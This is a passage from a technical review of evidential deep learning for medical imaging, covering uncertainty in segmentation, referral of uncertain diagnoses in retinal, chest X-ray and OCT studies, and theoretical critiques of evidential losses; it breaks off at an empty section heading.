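They also tested active learning, in which a network chooses the images that an expert should label next. In each of 50 rounds they added the most uncertain slices, 6 at a time for the prostate and 20 for the heart. By the end, the networks had used 75 per cent of the prostate training slices and 68 per cent of the heart slices, and were about as accurate as with all of them. On the heart, choosing by evidential uncertainty gave a Dice of 0.94, the same as entropy, and a random choice gave 0.93. On the prostate all the methods scored 0.80 or 0.81, so the evidential uncertainty did not save any labelling on either organ. The evidential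 networks had the higher pixel correlation after active learning (0.48 against 0.22 on the heart, 0.52 against 0.26 on the prostate), but they had that advantage without it too.

### Teaching the uncertainty rules about edges and noise

None of the losses so far say where in the image the uncertainty should be high. Li, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation*, add this as three rules:

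- Along the boundary of an organ, uncertainty should be lower where the edge is sharp and higher where it is faint.
- Near a boundary, more noise should mean more uncertainty.
- Far from any boundary, uncertainty should stay close to zero however noisy the image is.

The rule about edges becomes a loss on pairs of boundary pixels, max(0, (uᵢ − uⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)), where u is the uncertainty and g measures how sharply the brightness changes. The loss is positive only if the pixel with the sharper edge also has the higher uncertainty. For the other two rules, the network processes the same image with different amounts of added noise, and the loss compares the results.

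On MRI scans of the heart, the correlation between edge sharpness and uncertainty was −0.43 with the rules and +0.11 with DEviS. DEviS was therefore slightly more uncertain along sharp edges than along faint ones. On photographs of the optic nerve, the rules had little effect, and the correlation was −0.06 with them and +0.04 with DEviS. Dice scores were slightly higher with the rules than with DEviS on both datasets, at 91.1 against 90.4 per cent for the heart and 84.5 against 83.1 per cent for the optic nerve.

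The rules made the uncertainty map worse at marking errors. On the heart scans, the overlap between uncertain and wrong pixels was 0.22, compared with 0.27 for DEviS, and on the eye photographs it was 0.28, compared with 0.36. Removing the rules from Li and colleagues' own network raised the overlap on the eye photographs from 0.28 to 0.34. They accept the lower overlap in exchange for a map that people can interpret, but the loss is large for someone who wants to catch mistakes.

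Their robustness test, which they describe as out-of-distribution, adds noise of increasing strength. The network's accuracy and calibration changed less than those of the other methods. But it had seen added noise throughout training, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform on images from a new scanner.

The rule about interiors could do harm because it trains the network to give low uncertainty far from any edge it has drawn, and a tumour that it misses completely may lie there. If a patient had a disease absent from the training data, a radiologist would want to see high uncertainty in the middle of an organ.

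Sui and colleagues developed the method further and tested it on heart MRI, skin photographs and heart CT, altering the images only with blur and noise. Their version was the only one of six methods whose uncertainty followed the edge, noise and distance rules on all three datasets. On heart CT, though, it had the weakest link between uncertainty and distance from the boundary of all the methods, including DEviS. The measures mostly check whether the network's uncertainty follows the rules it was trained on. Sui and colleagues also measure the accuracy of the outlines, but not whether uncertain pixels are wrong more often.

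Their version also sets the prior counts in proportion to how common each class is. If lesions cover 5 per cent of the training pixels, the prior counts for background and lesion are 1.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. A pixel with no evidence gets a lesion probability of 0.05, so the network labels it background. The vacuity is still 1, which records the uncertainty, but anyone who looks only at the outline will see healthy tissue.

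### Scans that the network should never have received

A hospital's automatic pipeline can send the wrong scan to a network without anyone noticing. Lambert and colleagues, whose networks for multiple sclerosis lesions were described earlier, tested this with eight artificial changes and six real ones. The artificial changes included motion, noise and missing slices. The real ones were two wrong types of MRI scan, patients with brain tumours, scans where the software had failed to remove the skull, and two multiple sclerosis datasets recorded elsewhere.

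One version of each network outlined only the lesions, and another also labelled six brain regions. The table gives the OOD AUROC for the real changes and for missing slices. Feature distance is similar to the Mahalanobis distance described earlier.

| | Softmax, lesions only | MC dropout, lesions only | Ensemble, lesions only | Ensemble, with anatomy | Feature distance, lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
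| Wrong scan type (T1) | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Wrong scan type (T1 with contrast agent) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Brain tumours | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Skull left in | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Outside dataset, ISBI 2015 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Outside dataset, MSSEG-2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Missing slices (artificial) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

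The scans with contrast agent are the most worrying case. All the networks had a Dice score of 0.00 on them, yet the lesion-only versions were, if anything, less uncertain than on familiar scans. As with the spikes described earlier, this is probably because a network that finds no lesions can be confident almost everywhere.

A network trained to label the white matter, grey matter and brain stem as well as lesions has to use the rest of the image. Lambert and colleagues suggest that training on lesions alone discards information that would reveal an unusual scan. Software can generate the extra labels automatically, and adding them hardly changed the accuracy of the lesion outlines. They did not help much with scans that had missing slices, perhaps because a truncated scan contains less brain to be uncertain about.

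The study didn't test evidential networks, so these results aren't direct evidence against them. But most of the evidential networks in this section have the same design weakness of separating one organ or lesion from everything else. Their losses don't prevent them from assigning high evidence to "background" on a scan of the wrong type, which would make vacuity low. A version that also labels the anatomy would be easy to build, and the 14 changes would be a good test for it.

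### A test at another hospital

Segmentation studies often test on data closely related to the training data, as *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for describing medical image datasets, points out.

Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, also tested their networks at a second hospital. The networks outline meningiomas, the most common tumours that originate in or around the brain. The researchers trained them on 1,655 MRI scans of 788 patients at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), then tested them on 68 scans of 43 other patients there and on 353 patients at Duke University.

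Single evidential networks can be unreliable, so one method combines five. One version uses five networks of the same design, and the other mixes three designs. The combined output gives a range for the tumour's volume that should contain the true volume 95 per cent of the time. To calculate this range, the software draws 1,000 tumour probabilities for each voxel from the networks' distributions. The smallest volume in the range includes every voxel for which at least 97.5 per cent of the draws exceed one half, and the largest includes every voxel for which at least 2.5 per cent do. With a single network, a voxel with seven units of evidence for tumour and one against would just be included in the smallest volume, but a voxel with six for and one against would not.

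| | Share of true volumes inside the 95% range, UCSF | Same, Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Five evidential networks, mixed designs | 93% | 73% |
| Five evidential networks, one design | 87% | 61% |
| MC dropout, two settings | 66% and 72% | 18% to 21% |

The outlines were as good at Duke as at UCSF, with median Dice scores of 0.92 to 0.93 for every method, but the uncertainty estimates were worse. With the mixed designs, the true volume fell outside the 95 per cent range for about 96 of the 353 Duke patients, compared with about 18 expected from a correct range. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of the outlines would have missed this problem.

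The evidential networks still performed far better than dropout, partly because their ranges were wider. Wider ranges were also more consistently linked to larger errors in volume. But Guennoun and colleagues also trained an ordinary ensemble of five networks, and they report its accuracy but not how often its range contained the true volume. The advantage over dropout could therefore come mostly from using five networks rather than from the evidential method.

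The two hospitals had different patients and scanners. The skull had also been removed from the Duke scans but not from the UCSF ones, and Guennoun and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. The hospitals may also draw the edge of a tumour differently, which would change the volume taken as true even if the image were the same.

The ranges are meant to help doctors follow a tumour over the years. If the ranges from two scans don't overlap, the tumour has probably grown or shrunk; otherwise, the difference may be measurement error. Ranges that are too narrow make measurement error look like growth, which could lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

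## Diagnosing from images and referring uncertain cases

A segmentation network can mark the part of an outline that a doctor should check. A diagnostic network gives one answer for the whole image, such as "diabetic retinopathy" or "normal", so its uncertainty mainly helps decide who should read that image. In the usual procedure, called referral, the network classifies every image, the patients with the most uncertain results go to a specialist, and the study reports accuracy on the rest.

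### What referral does to the error rate

Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 patients from their images and gets 100 wrong. The clinic refers the 200 patients whose diagnoses are most uncertain, 60 of whom the network misdiagnosed. The network's diagnosis then stands for the other 800 patients and is wrong for 40 of them, or 5 per cent. If the clinic had referred 200 patients at random, about 20 of them would have been misdiagnosed, leaving about 80 errors among the other 800, which is still 10 per cent.

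An error rate of 5 per cent among patients who are not referred is hard to interpret without the referral rate. If a model misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, a clinic that refers 200 patients, including 60 of the errors, is left with 40 errors in 800 diagnoses, or 5 per cent. A clinic that refers 600 patients, including 80 of the errors, is left with 20 errors in 400, which is also 5 per cent, but its specialists have three times as much work.

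The outcome for the referred patients matters just as much. In the first example, the network misread 60 of the 200 referred images. If the specialist misreads 10 of the 200, the clinic makes 50 errors in total, half as many as the network alone. If the specialist also misreads 60, the total stays at 100. That could happen, because an image that is hard for the network may be hard for a person too.

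*Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on medical images, and found their reporting too varied to combine the results in a meta-analysis. MC dropout was the most common method for estimating uncertainty.

### Diabetic eye disease, with dropout

Research on referral predates evidential networks. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They measured uncertainty as the spread of the probabilities predicted with MC dropout.

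The training photographs came from a public competition on the website Kaggle, where clinicians had graded the disease in five stages. On the 53,576 Kaggle test photographs, referring the most uncertain 20 per cent raised accuracy from about 87 per cent on the full set to at least 90 per cent on the rest. Of every 1,000 photographs, the 200 referred therefore contained at least 50 of the roughly 130 errors, compared with about 26 if the referrals had been random.

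Leibig and colleagues also tested the networks on Messidor, a separate public collection of 1,200 photographs. The table gives the diagnostic AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The error AUROC used in earlier sections instead measures how well uncertainty ranks mistakes above correct predictions.

| Test set and task | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
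|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild disease or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate disease or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild disease or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate disease or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referral helped as much on Messidor as on Kaggle, so the ranking carried over to another collection. But Messidor was the easier dataset, and the study compares fixed shares of each test set without testing how many Messidor patients an uncertainty threshold set on Kaggle would refer.

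The most uncertain photographs were usually close to the boundary between healthy and diseased. When the task was to detect mild disease, most of the referred photographs showed healthy or mildly diseased eyes. Photographs from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye were also referred more often. At one threshold, they made up nearly 20 per cent of the referred images and about 8 per cent of the rest.

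Dropout uncertainty helped with hard cases of a known disease but could not reliably screen out unrelated images. When Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 everyday photographs, the uncertainty on these overlapped heavily with the uncertainty on the Kaggle eye images. A separate model of a network's internal features distinguished the two groups much better.

### Chest X-rays

*Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2019) applies the evidential method to chest X-rays. For each abnormality, a network outputs evidence for its presence and for its absence. The loss is the squared error with the KL term, as in the original method. The training images came from ChestX-Ray8, a public set of 112,120 X-rays, and from PLCO, a cancer screening trial with 185,421 X-rays.

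Rejection was tested on 565 PLCO images that two radiologists had reread. Each image's label was the majority vote of the two new readings and the original one. The table compares the diagnostic AUC of the evidential network with that of an older network by Guendel and colleagues.

| Finding | Evidential, none rejected | 10% rejected | 25% rejected | 50% rejected | Older network, none rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
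| Granuloma (calcified nodule) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Fibrosis | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Scarring | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Bone or soft-tissue lesion | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Heart abnormality | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The abstract reports an 8 per cent improvement, to 0.91, with under 25 per cent of images rejected. The averages in the table show an improvement of about 7 per cent over the older network's 0.85, most of it from rejecting images. With none rejected, the evidential network is only 0.01 ahead. Comparing 0.91 with 0.85 is not a fair test of the two networks, because the older one had to diagnose every patient.

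In *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) include a fairer comparison for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They let an ordinary network reject images too, starting with those whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, and report that this did not work well. But an ordinary network's best cut-off for a rare finding is often far below 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.2, the doubtful images are those near 0.2, and an image at 0.5 is a fairly clear positive. Rejecting images near 0.5 then removes correct detections and keeps the doubtful cases. The softmax baseline in the retinopathy study, which did worse than random referral on one task, also treated 0.5 as the point of greatest doubt.

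Ghesu and colleagues call their uncertainty orthogonal to the predicted probability, but with two classes the measures are closely linked. Each class's probability is its belief plus half the vacuity. If the less likely class has no evidence, which is what the KL term encourages, the vacuity is exactly twice that class's probability. Four example X-rays in the 2019 paper have these values:

| Predicted probability of effusion | Twice the smaller class probability | Vacuity |
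|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In three of the four, the vacuity gives almost no information beyond the probability, so rejecting cases by the evidential network's own class probabilities might have worked nearly as well.

The extended study also covers ultrasound and brain MRI. In distinguishing left from right kidneys on ultrasound, rejecting 20 per cent of the images raised the AUC from 0.972 to 0.991. In finding small brain metastases, rejecting half of the slices raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.925, and rejecting 80 per cent raised it to 0.96. The metastasis test involved only 16 patients. A system that leaves four fifths of the slices to a radiologist also saves little work.

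None of these tests used images from hospitals outside the collections that supplied the training data. The chest X-ray papers also don't make clear whether the training set included other images of the test patients. They describe choosing the test images at random, then splitting the remaining images by patient.

### When the label itself is doubtful

The labels in ChestX-Ray8 come from software that extracted findings from radiologists' written reports. Ghesu and colleagues had four radiologists reread 689 of these X-rays for pleural effusion and agree on a label for each. Their model's average uncertainty was 0.41 on the images whose label the radiologists changed and 0.16 on the others.

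Ghesu and colleagues conclude that the network can recognise images with wrong labels. However, the labels were changed for two reasons. In some cases the effusion was subtle or the image was poor, so high uncertainty is appropriate. In others the image was easy and the software had presumably extracted the wrong label from the report, so a good network should be confident and contradict the label. The average of 0.41 combines both groups and does not show how the network performed on either.

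They also used the uncertainty to clean the training data. Removing the most uncertain 15 per cent of the training images and retraining raised the AUC for effusion from 0.89 to 0.93. This method also risks removing correctly labelled images of unusual cases, which a network needs to recognise such cases later.

Doubtful labels also make the benefit of referral harder to measure. Suppose five equally good radiologists split three to two on an image. The best possible prediction is a probability of 0.6, but the majority label will still disagree with a randomly chosen radiologist 40 per cent of the time. If 50 of 1,000 images are so ambiguous that their labels are effectively random, any network will get about 25 of them "wrong". Referring all 50 removes about 25 errors from the score, but a specialist who sees only the same image cannot settle these cases either. Ghesu and colleagues cite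 a study in which nine radiologists detected on average only about half of the abnormalities on chest X-rays, so referral to a single radiologist is a weak safeguard for subtle findings.

Zandehshahvar, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Severity Assessment of Lung Disease from Chest X-Rays*, compared a network's uncertainty with disagreement between readers. They trained an MC dropout network on X-rays of COVID-19 patients at a US hospital, and up to eight readers graded each image as normal, mild, moderate or severe. All the readers agreed on only 18 per cent of the images. The network's predictive entropy was higher where the readers' grades differed more. Mean entropy was 0.35 for normal lungs, 0.55 for mild disease, 0.64 for moderate disease and 0.36 for severe disease.

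A measure of ambiguity should behave this way, since the middle grades each border two others. Zandehshahvar and colleagues also tested the network's accuracy at a hospital in South Korea, where the AUC was 0.86, against 0.94 at the US hospital. But they report the link between uncertainty and disagreement only for the US images, and they did not set a referral threshold.

### Retinal photographs with diseases the network does not know

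A screening clinic also sees diseases that were missing from the network's training data. *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents UIOS, an evidential network designed for this situation. UIOS distinguishes nine categories, including normal eyes, glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. The researchers trained it on 6,016 photographs from five eye clinics with different camera models.

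Their loss adds a cross-entropy on the beliefs to the expected cross-entropy and the KL term. The added term is meant to keep the network confident on clear images. They set the referral threshold using 2,008 separate photographs from the same clinics and kept it for every later test.

The threshold maximises twice the share of errors caught minus the share of correct predictions flagged. This rule favours caution more strongly than the factor of two suggests. Suppose a network misreads 30 of 1,000 images. A threshold that catches 80 per cent of the errors and flags 8 per cent of the correct predictions scores 1.52, while one that catches 90 per cent and flags 25 per cent scores 1.55. The second threshold scores higher because it catches three more errors, even though it refers 165 more patients whose images the network read correctly.

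The chosen threshold was a vacuity of 0.1158. With nine classes, an image needs about 69 units of evidence to avoid referral. These are the results for known conditions, per 1,000 images:

| Test images | Referred | Referred but read correctly | Referred and misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same five clinics | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| Public set from the Shantou eye centre | 232 | 154 | 78 |
| Early or ambiguous disease | 476 | 301 | 175 |

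The referral rate rose from 10 to 48 per cent although the threshold stayed the same. A clinic staffed for the first rate would need almost five times as many specialists if its patients resembled the last group. Part of the increase is justified, because the network made more mistakes in that group and many of the misread images were uncertain enough to be referred. But in every group, the network had read most of the referred images correctly.

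Neither of the last two test sets clearly comes from a new hospital. The Joint Shantou International Eye Center, where several of the researchers work, published the second set. The researchers built the third set by choosing photographs with early or unusual signs of disease. This tests the model on harder cases, but the cameras and patients may be much the same as in training.

Wang and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a disease's cases that the network finds with how often its diagnoses of that disease are right. On the ambiguous photographs, UIOS scored 77.2 per cent without referral and 91.9 per cent with it, while an ordinary network that had to diagnose every photograph scored 64.7 per cent. About half of the gain reported in the abstract, from 64.7 to 91.9 per cent, therefore comes from referring the hardest 48 per cent of the photographs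 to a doctor.

The study also set a separate threshold for each of softmax entropy, MC dropout, an ensemble and test-time augmentation. UIOS had the highest F1 score after referral, although its lead over the ensemble was not statistically significant on photographs from the training clinics. To save compute, the ensemble was built from several stages of a single training run. Networks from the same run tend to make similar mistakes, so five separately trained ones would have been a stronger baseline.

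### A retinal scanner the network has not seen

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to produce cross-sections of the retina. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2024) added an evidential output to RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images. They kept RETFound's weights fixed and trained small additional layers to recognise 11 conditions. They trained this system, FMUE, on images taken at the Shantou centre with two Topcon devices.

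They tested it on 19,046 images from the same centre and on 7,416 images from five public datasets recorded with other scanners. This is the clearest test of a change in equipment among these evidential studies of diagnosis.

| | Same centre | Five outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no referral | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Images referred | 9.9% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 98.6% | 92.7% |
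| Share of all errors caught | 63% | 66% |

The last row follows from the other three. At the home centre, FMUE caught 63 per cent of its errors by referring a tenth of the images. On other scanners, it had to refer almost half of the images to catch 66 per cent, while referring the same number at random would have caught 48 per cent. Most of the additional uncertainty was therefore unrelated to errors. FMUE had correctly read about 84 per cent of the outside images it referred. Peng and colleagues suggest that the change of scanner was the reason, and they plan to train on more scanners.

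The published results for the outside datasets contradict each other. Accuracy after referral is at least 94.2 per cent on each of the five datasets, so the overall figure cannot be 92.7 per cent. The separate results imply that FMUE referred about 58 per cent of the images and was right on 98 per cent of the rest. It would then be much better at ranking errors than the overall results suggest, but would refer even more images. Either way, a clinic with a different scanner would have to send about half or more of its patients to a specialist.

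The study compares FMUE's referrals only with those of UIOS. It treats plain RETFound as having no uncertainty estimate, although RETFound's predictions could also have been ranked by their class probabilities. Before referral, RETFound's accuracy on the outside images was 88.1 per cent, almost as high as FMUE's. The study therefore doesn't show that the evidential output is better for referral than the softmax it replaced.

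Peng and colleagues also had two ophthalmologists read 1,000 of the images. The doctors' average F1 scores were 62 and 77 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for FMUE. FMUE flagged 144 of these images. The study's reported odds ratio of 8.4 implies that FMUE had misread about 29 of them and read the other 80 per cent correctly. Sending the flagged images to either doctor could easily have added more errors than it removed.

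The doctors were at a disadvantage because they saw a single slice instead of the full 3D scan they would normally look through. A referral helps only if the specialist has more information than the network had, such as the whole scan, a second type of image or an examination of the patient.

FMUE's uncertainty was not linked to disagreement between the two doctors, unlike the entropy in the COVID-19 study. Peng and colleagues explain that disagreement reflects ambiguity in the data, while their score reflects what the model doesn't know. This fits the theory of vacuity. But they also attribute many of the flagged images to signs that several diseases share, such as swelling, which occurs in both diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins, and shared signs also make the data ambiguous. The doctors disagreed on 42.5 per cent of the images, perhaps because single slices are hard to read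 rather than because the diseases look alike.

A later version of the study, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI reliability*, extends the system to 16 conditions.

*Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* describes a stricter way to choose the threshold. Its system, which is Bayesian rather than evidential, distinguishes two common types of lung cancer on tissue slides. The paper divides the training data in two nested rounds, so that the slides used to set the threshold are never used to check it, and then applies the threshold to two large outside datasets from several institutions. The procedure does not depend on how the network computes its uncertainty, so it would work equally well for an evidential network.

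### Unknown disease, poor image or hard case

A flagged patient may have a disease outside the network's list, an unusable image or a borderline case of a known disease. The two retinal systems were tested on all of these, using the referral thresholds described above:

| Share of images flagged | UIOS, photographs | FMUE, OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions, home clinics | 10% | 10% |
| Known conditions, outside datasets | 23% | 48% |
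| Known conditions, early or ambiguous | 48% | not tested separately |
| Unknown diseases, home clinics | 87% | 85% |
| Unknown diseases, outside datasets | 82% | 90% |
| Poor-quality images | 89% | 91% |

Both systems flagged most of the unknown diseases, which supports the claim that low evidence can indicate unfamiliar inputs. However, softmax entropy did slightly better than UIOS on the outside set of unknown diseases, so detecting them does not require an evidential network. UIOS also gave a confident retinal diagnosis to about 650 (4 per cent) of 17,125 everyday photographs.

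A flag is less useful when many familiar images also trigger it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an unknown disease. At its home clinics, UIOS would flag 17 of those 20 and about 96 of the other patients, so roughly one flagged patient in seven would have an unknown disease. On an unfamiliar scanner, FMUE would flag 18 of the 20 and about 470 others, so the share would fall to about one in 27. A specialist who finds a familiar condition in 26 out of 27 referrals may stop looking for anything else.

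Wang and colleagues base every flag on vacuity, which rose for hard cases of known diseases as well as for unknown diseases. This happens because the KL term in the usual training reduces evidence on images that the network tends to get wrong. Dissonance, the measure of conflicting beliefs, might help separate the two groups. An eye with signs of two known diseases should produce plenty of conflicting evidence, while an unknown disease should produce little evidence of any kind. But Gao and colleagues note that dissonance contains elements of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so a clinic would have to test whether it sorts real patients correctly.

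Image quality needs a separate check while the patient is still there and the image can be retaken. The low-quality photographs in the UIOS study were too poor for doctors to use, so the results don't show whether the network would flag a slightly blurred photograph that hides a small haemorrhage.

### Who gets referred

An average referral rate can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients belong to a group that is rare in the training data, and the threshold refers 40 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of everyone else. The overall rate is only 11.5 per cent, but members of the group are four times as likely to face a second appointment and a delay. It would be more dangerous if the network were confidently wrong about these patients, because the threshold would refer few of them and the rest would go home with the wrong diagnosis.

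The main results of the two retinal studies give accuracy for each disease but referral rates only for whole test sets, and they do not separate patients by age, sex or ethnicity. The results by disease show that referral does not protect all patients equally. On the early and ambiguous photographs, UIOS reached an average F1 score of 91.9 per cent after referral, but only 76.6 per cent for age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, so patients with that disease who were not referred had a much less reliable diagnosis than the average suggests.

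## Why uncertainty can stay low on unfamiliar images

UIOS, the network for retinal photographs, gave confident diagnoses for hundreds of pictures that did not show an eye. These failures result from how an evidential network computes evidence, and more training data of the same kind would not necessarily prevent them.

### Evidence grows with the size of the features

The earlier layers of a classifier reduce an image to a list of numbers, called its features. For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is large if the features point in the same direction as the weights for that class, and it grows if the features get larger. Softplus or a similar function turns the sum into evidence. This calculation includes no measure of how many similar images the training set contained.

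Suppose a network with three classes processes an image of a familiar car and produces a raw output of 10 for car and strongly negative outputs for pedestrian and cyclist. The evidence is about (10, 0, 0), so S is 13 and the vacuity is 0.23. The network then processes an image of an unfamiliar object, a roadside shipping container whose metal edges trigger the same features three times as strongly. The evidence for car rises to about 30 and S to 33, so the vacuity falls to 0.09, lower than it was for the car. An exponential output makes this worse. A raw output of 2.3 gives 10 units of evidence, but three times that output gives about 1,000, and the vacuity drops to 0.003.

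Training pushes networks to produce more evidence. In the original loss, raising the evidence for the correct class from 10 to 30 lowers the squared-error part from 0.055 to 0.009. The KL term is zero in both cases because it excludes evidence for the correct class. Tang, Jia and colleagues argue in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) that networks lower the loss by enlarging their features and weights, and that they then assign large amounts of evidence even to random noise.

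### Feature collapse

A network can also fail on an unfamiliar object whose feature values are of normal size. To separate cars, pedestrians and cyclists, it only needs features that differ between those three classes, and the loss does not reward keeping others. If it recognises cyclists by a human torso above a narrow moving shape, a person on horseback may produce almost the same features. This is called feature collapse. The last layer then receives nearly the same numbers for the horse rider as for a cyclist, so it gives both nearly the same evidence, regardless of the loss or prior count.

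The shipping container's features were unusually large, so a detector that used them could still detect it. After feature collapse, an unfamiliar image has the same features as familiar ones, so a detector can't use them to tell the images apart. Training the network on a more demanding task may help keep the features different, as labelling the anatomy seems to have done for Lambert and colleagues' brain scans.

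### What single labels cannot teach

Several theoretical papers question whether the evidence is meaningful even on familiar images. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) simplifies the problem to coin tossing. A learner is given the results of some tosses and outputs a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. The distribution should be wide after 7 heads in 10 tosses and narrow after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

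The variance term in the evidential squared error penalizes uncertainty, so the learner minimizes its loss by placing the whole distribution at exactly 0.7, whether it has seen 10 tosses or 10,000. This ideal output corresponds to infinite evidence.

A KL penalty on the whole distribution prevents this, but the penalty's weight then controls the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the width of the best distribution by its entropy, which runs from 0 for a single point to about 10 for complete ignorance. After 100 tosses, the entropy was 6.5 with a weight of 0.1 and 9.7 with a weight of 10. With the larger weight, reaching 6.5 took 10,000 tosses, a hundred times as many as with the smaller one.

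The uncertainty in this simulation shrank as the tosses accumulated, but this may not count in favour of evidential learning, because the printed values fit a penalty applied once to the whole dataset. The paper's loss formula, like evidential training in practice, applies the penalty to every example. Each new toss would then add as much penalty as information, and the distribution would stay about equally wide.

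Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, doubt that a better loss can be found. For ordinary probabilities, squared error and cross-entropy are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. But a forecaster who is almost sure that a coin is fair, with α = (50, 50), and one who knows nothing about it, with α = (1, 1), both expect heads half the time. For any distribution they might report, both expect the same average loss on the next toss, so the same report is best for both. No loss on single labels can therefore make each forecaster prefer to report their own α.

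The theorem in the 2023 paper is stronger because, for two broad kinds of loss, it rules out even the weaker guarantee that an honest report is never worse than a dishonest one. Its conditions don't cover every possible loss, but they are meant to cover the kinds researchers use. Learning a distribution over probabilities directly would require observing many probabilities drawn from it, but each image has only one true probability. Bengs and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning needs a prior, which inevitably affects the uncertainty.

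### Comparing the evidence with retrained classifiers

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, suggest comparing an evidential network with an ordinary classifier trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. They call the spread of the classifier's predictions for one input the reference distribution. An evidential network should ideally produce the same spread in a single pass. The reference depends on the classifier's design, so they do not present it as the only correct one.

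They tested this on an artificial problem with one input and two classes, where they could draw as many training sets as they liked. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples from half of the input range and estimated the reference from 100 training sets. When they averaged the loss over the distribution without a penalty, the evidential network was almost completely certain everywhere. Adding a penalty widened its distributions, but none of the six penalty weights from 0 to 0.5 brought them close to the reference. The difference was clearest in the half of the range without training data.

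Like the Dice term, losses that depend only on the mean of the distribution, such as the marginal likelihood, depend on the proportions of the Dirichlet parameters and not on their total, so they don't determine the amount of evidence. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples with such a loss and no penalty, and the amount of evidence varied widely with the random starting values. Adding a penalty reduced the variation. They describe the penalty's effect as an uncertainty budget, because its weight fixes the total uncertainty the network can spread over the training data.

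### A target that does not depend on the amount of data

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) calculate the output that training pushes the network toward. They also find an error in the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point as zero instead of minus infinity. The 2024 derivation is therefore the safer basis for the objection.

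Take the expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty of weight λ on the evidence for all classes. The loss is lowest when

αₖ = 1 + pₖ/λ,

where pₖ is the true probability of class k for that image. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the target for an image that certainly shows a car is (11, 1, 1), with a vacuity of 0.23. For an image that is equally likely to be a car or a cyclist, the target is (6, 1, 6), and the vacuity is again 0.23. If the engineer lowers λ to 1/30, the vacuity falls to 0.09 for both. The number of training images does not appear in the formula.

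Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes from CIFAR-10. As the samples grew, accuracy on held-out images improved, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. An engineer therefore can't use this uncertainty to decide whether a network needs more data.

They also write the original squared-error method with the penalty on all classes, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempted the correct one. That exemption removes the fixed target, but it leaves the evidence for the correct class with no finite target when an image is unambiguous. The amount of evidence then depends on how long training lasts and on anything else that restrains the weights.

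The formula also covers only the kinds of image in the training data. It doesn't determine the vacuity for an image of something missing from that data, such as a shipping container, so the vacuity depends on where the container's features happen to lie.

### How well the replies meet the objections

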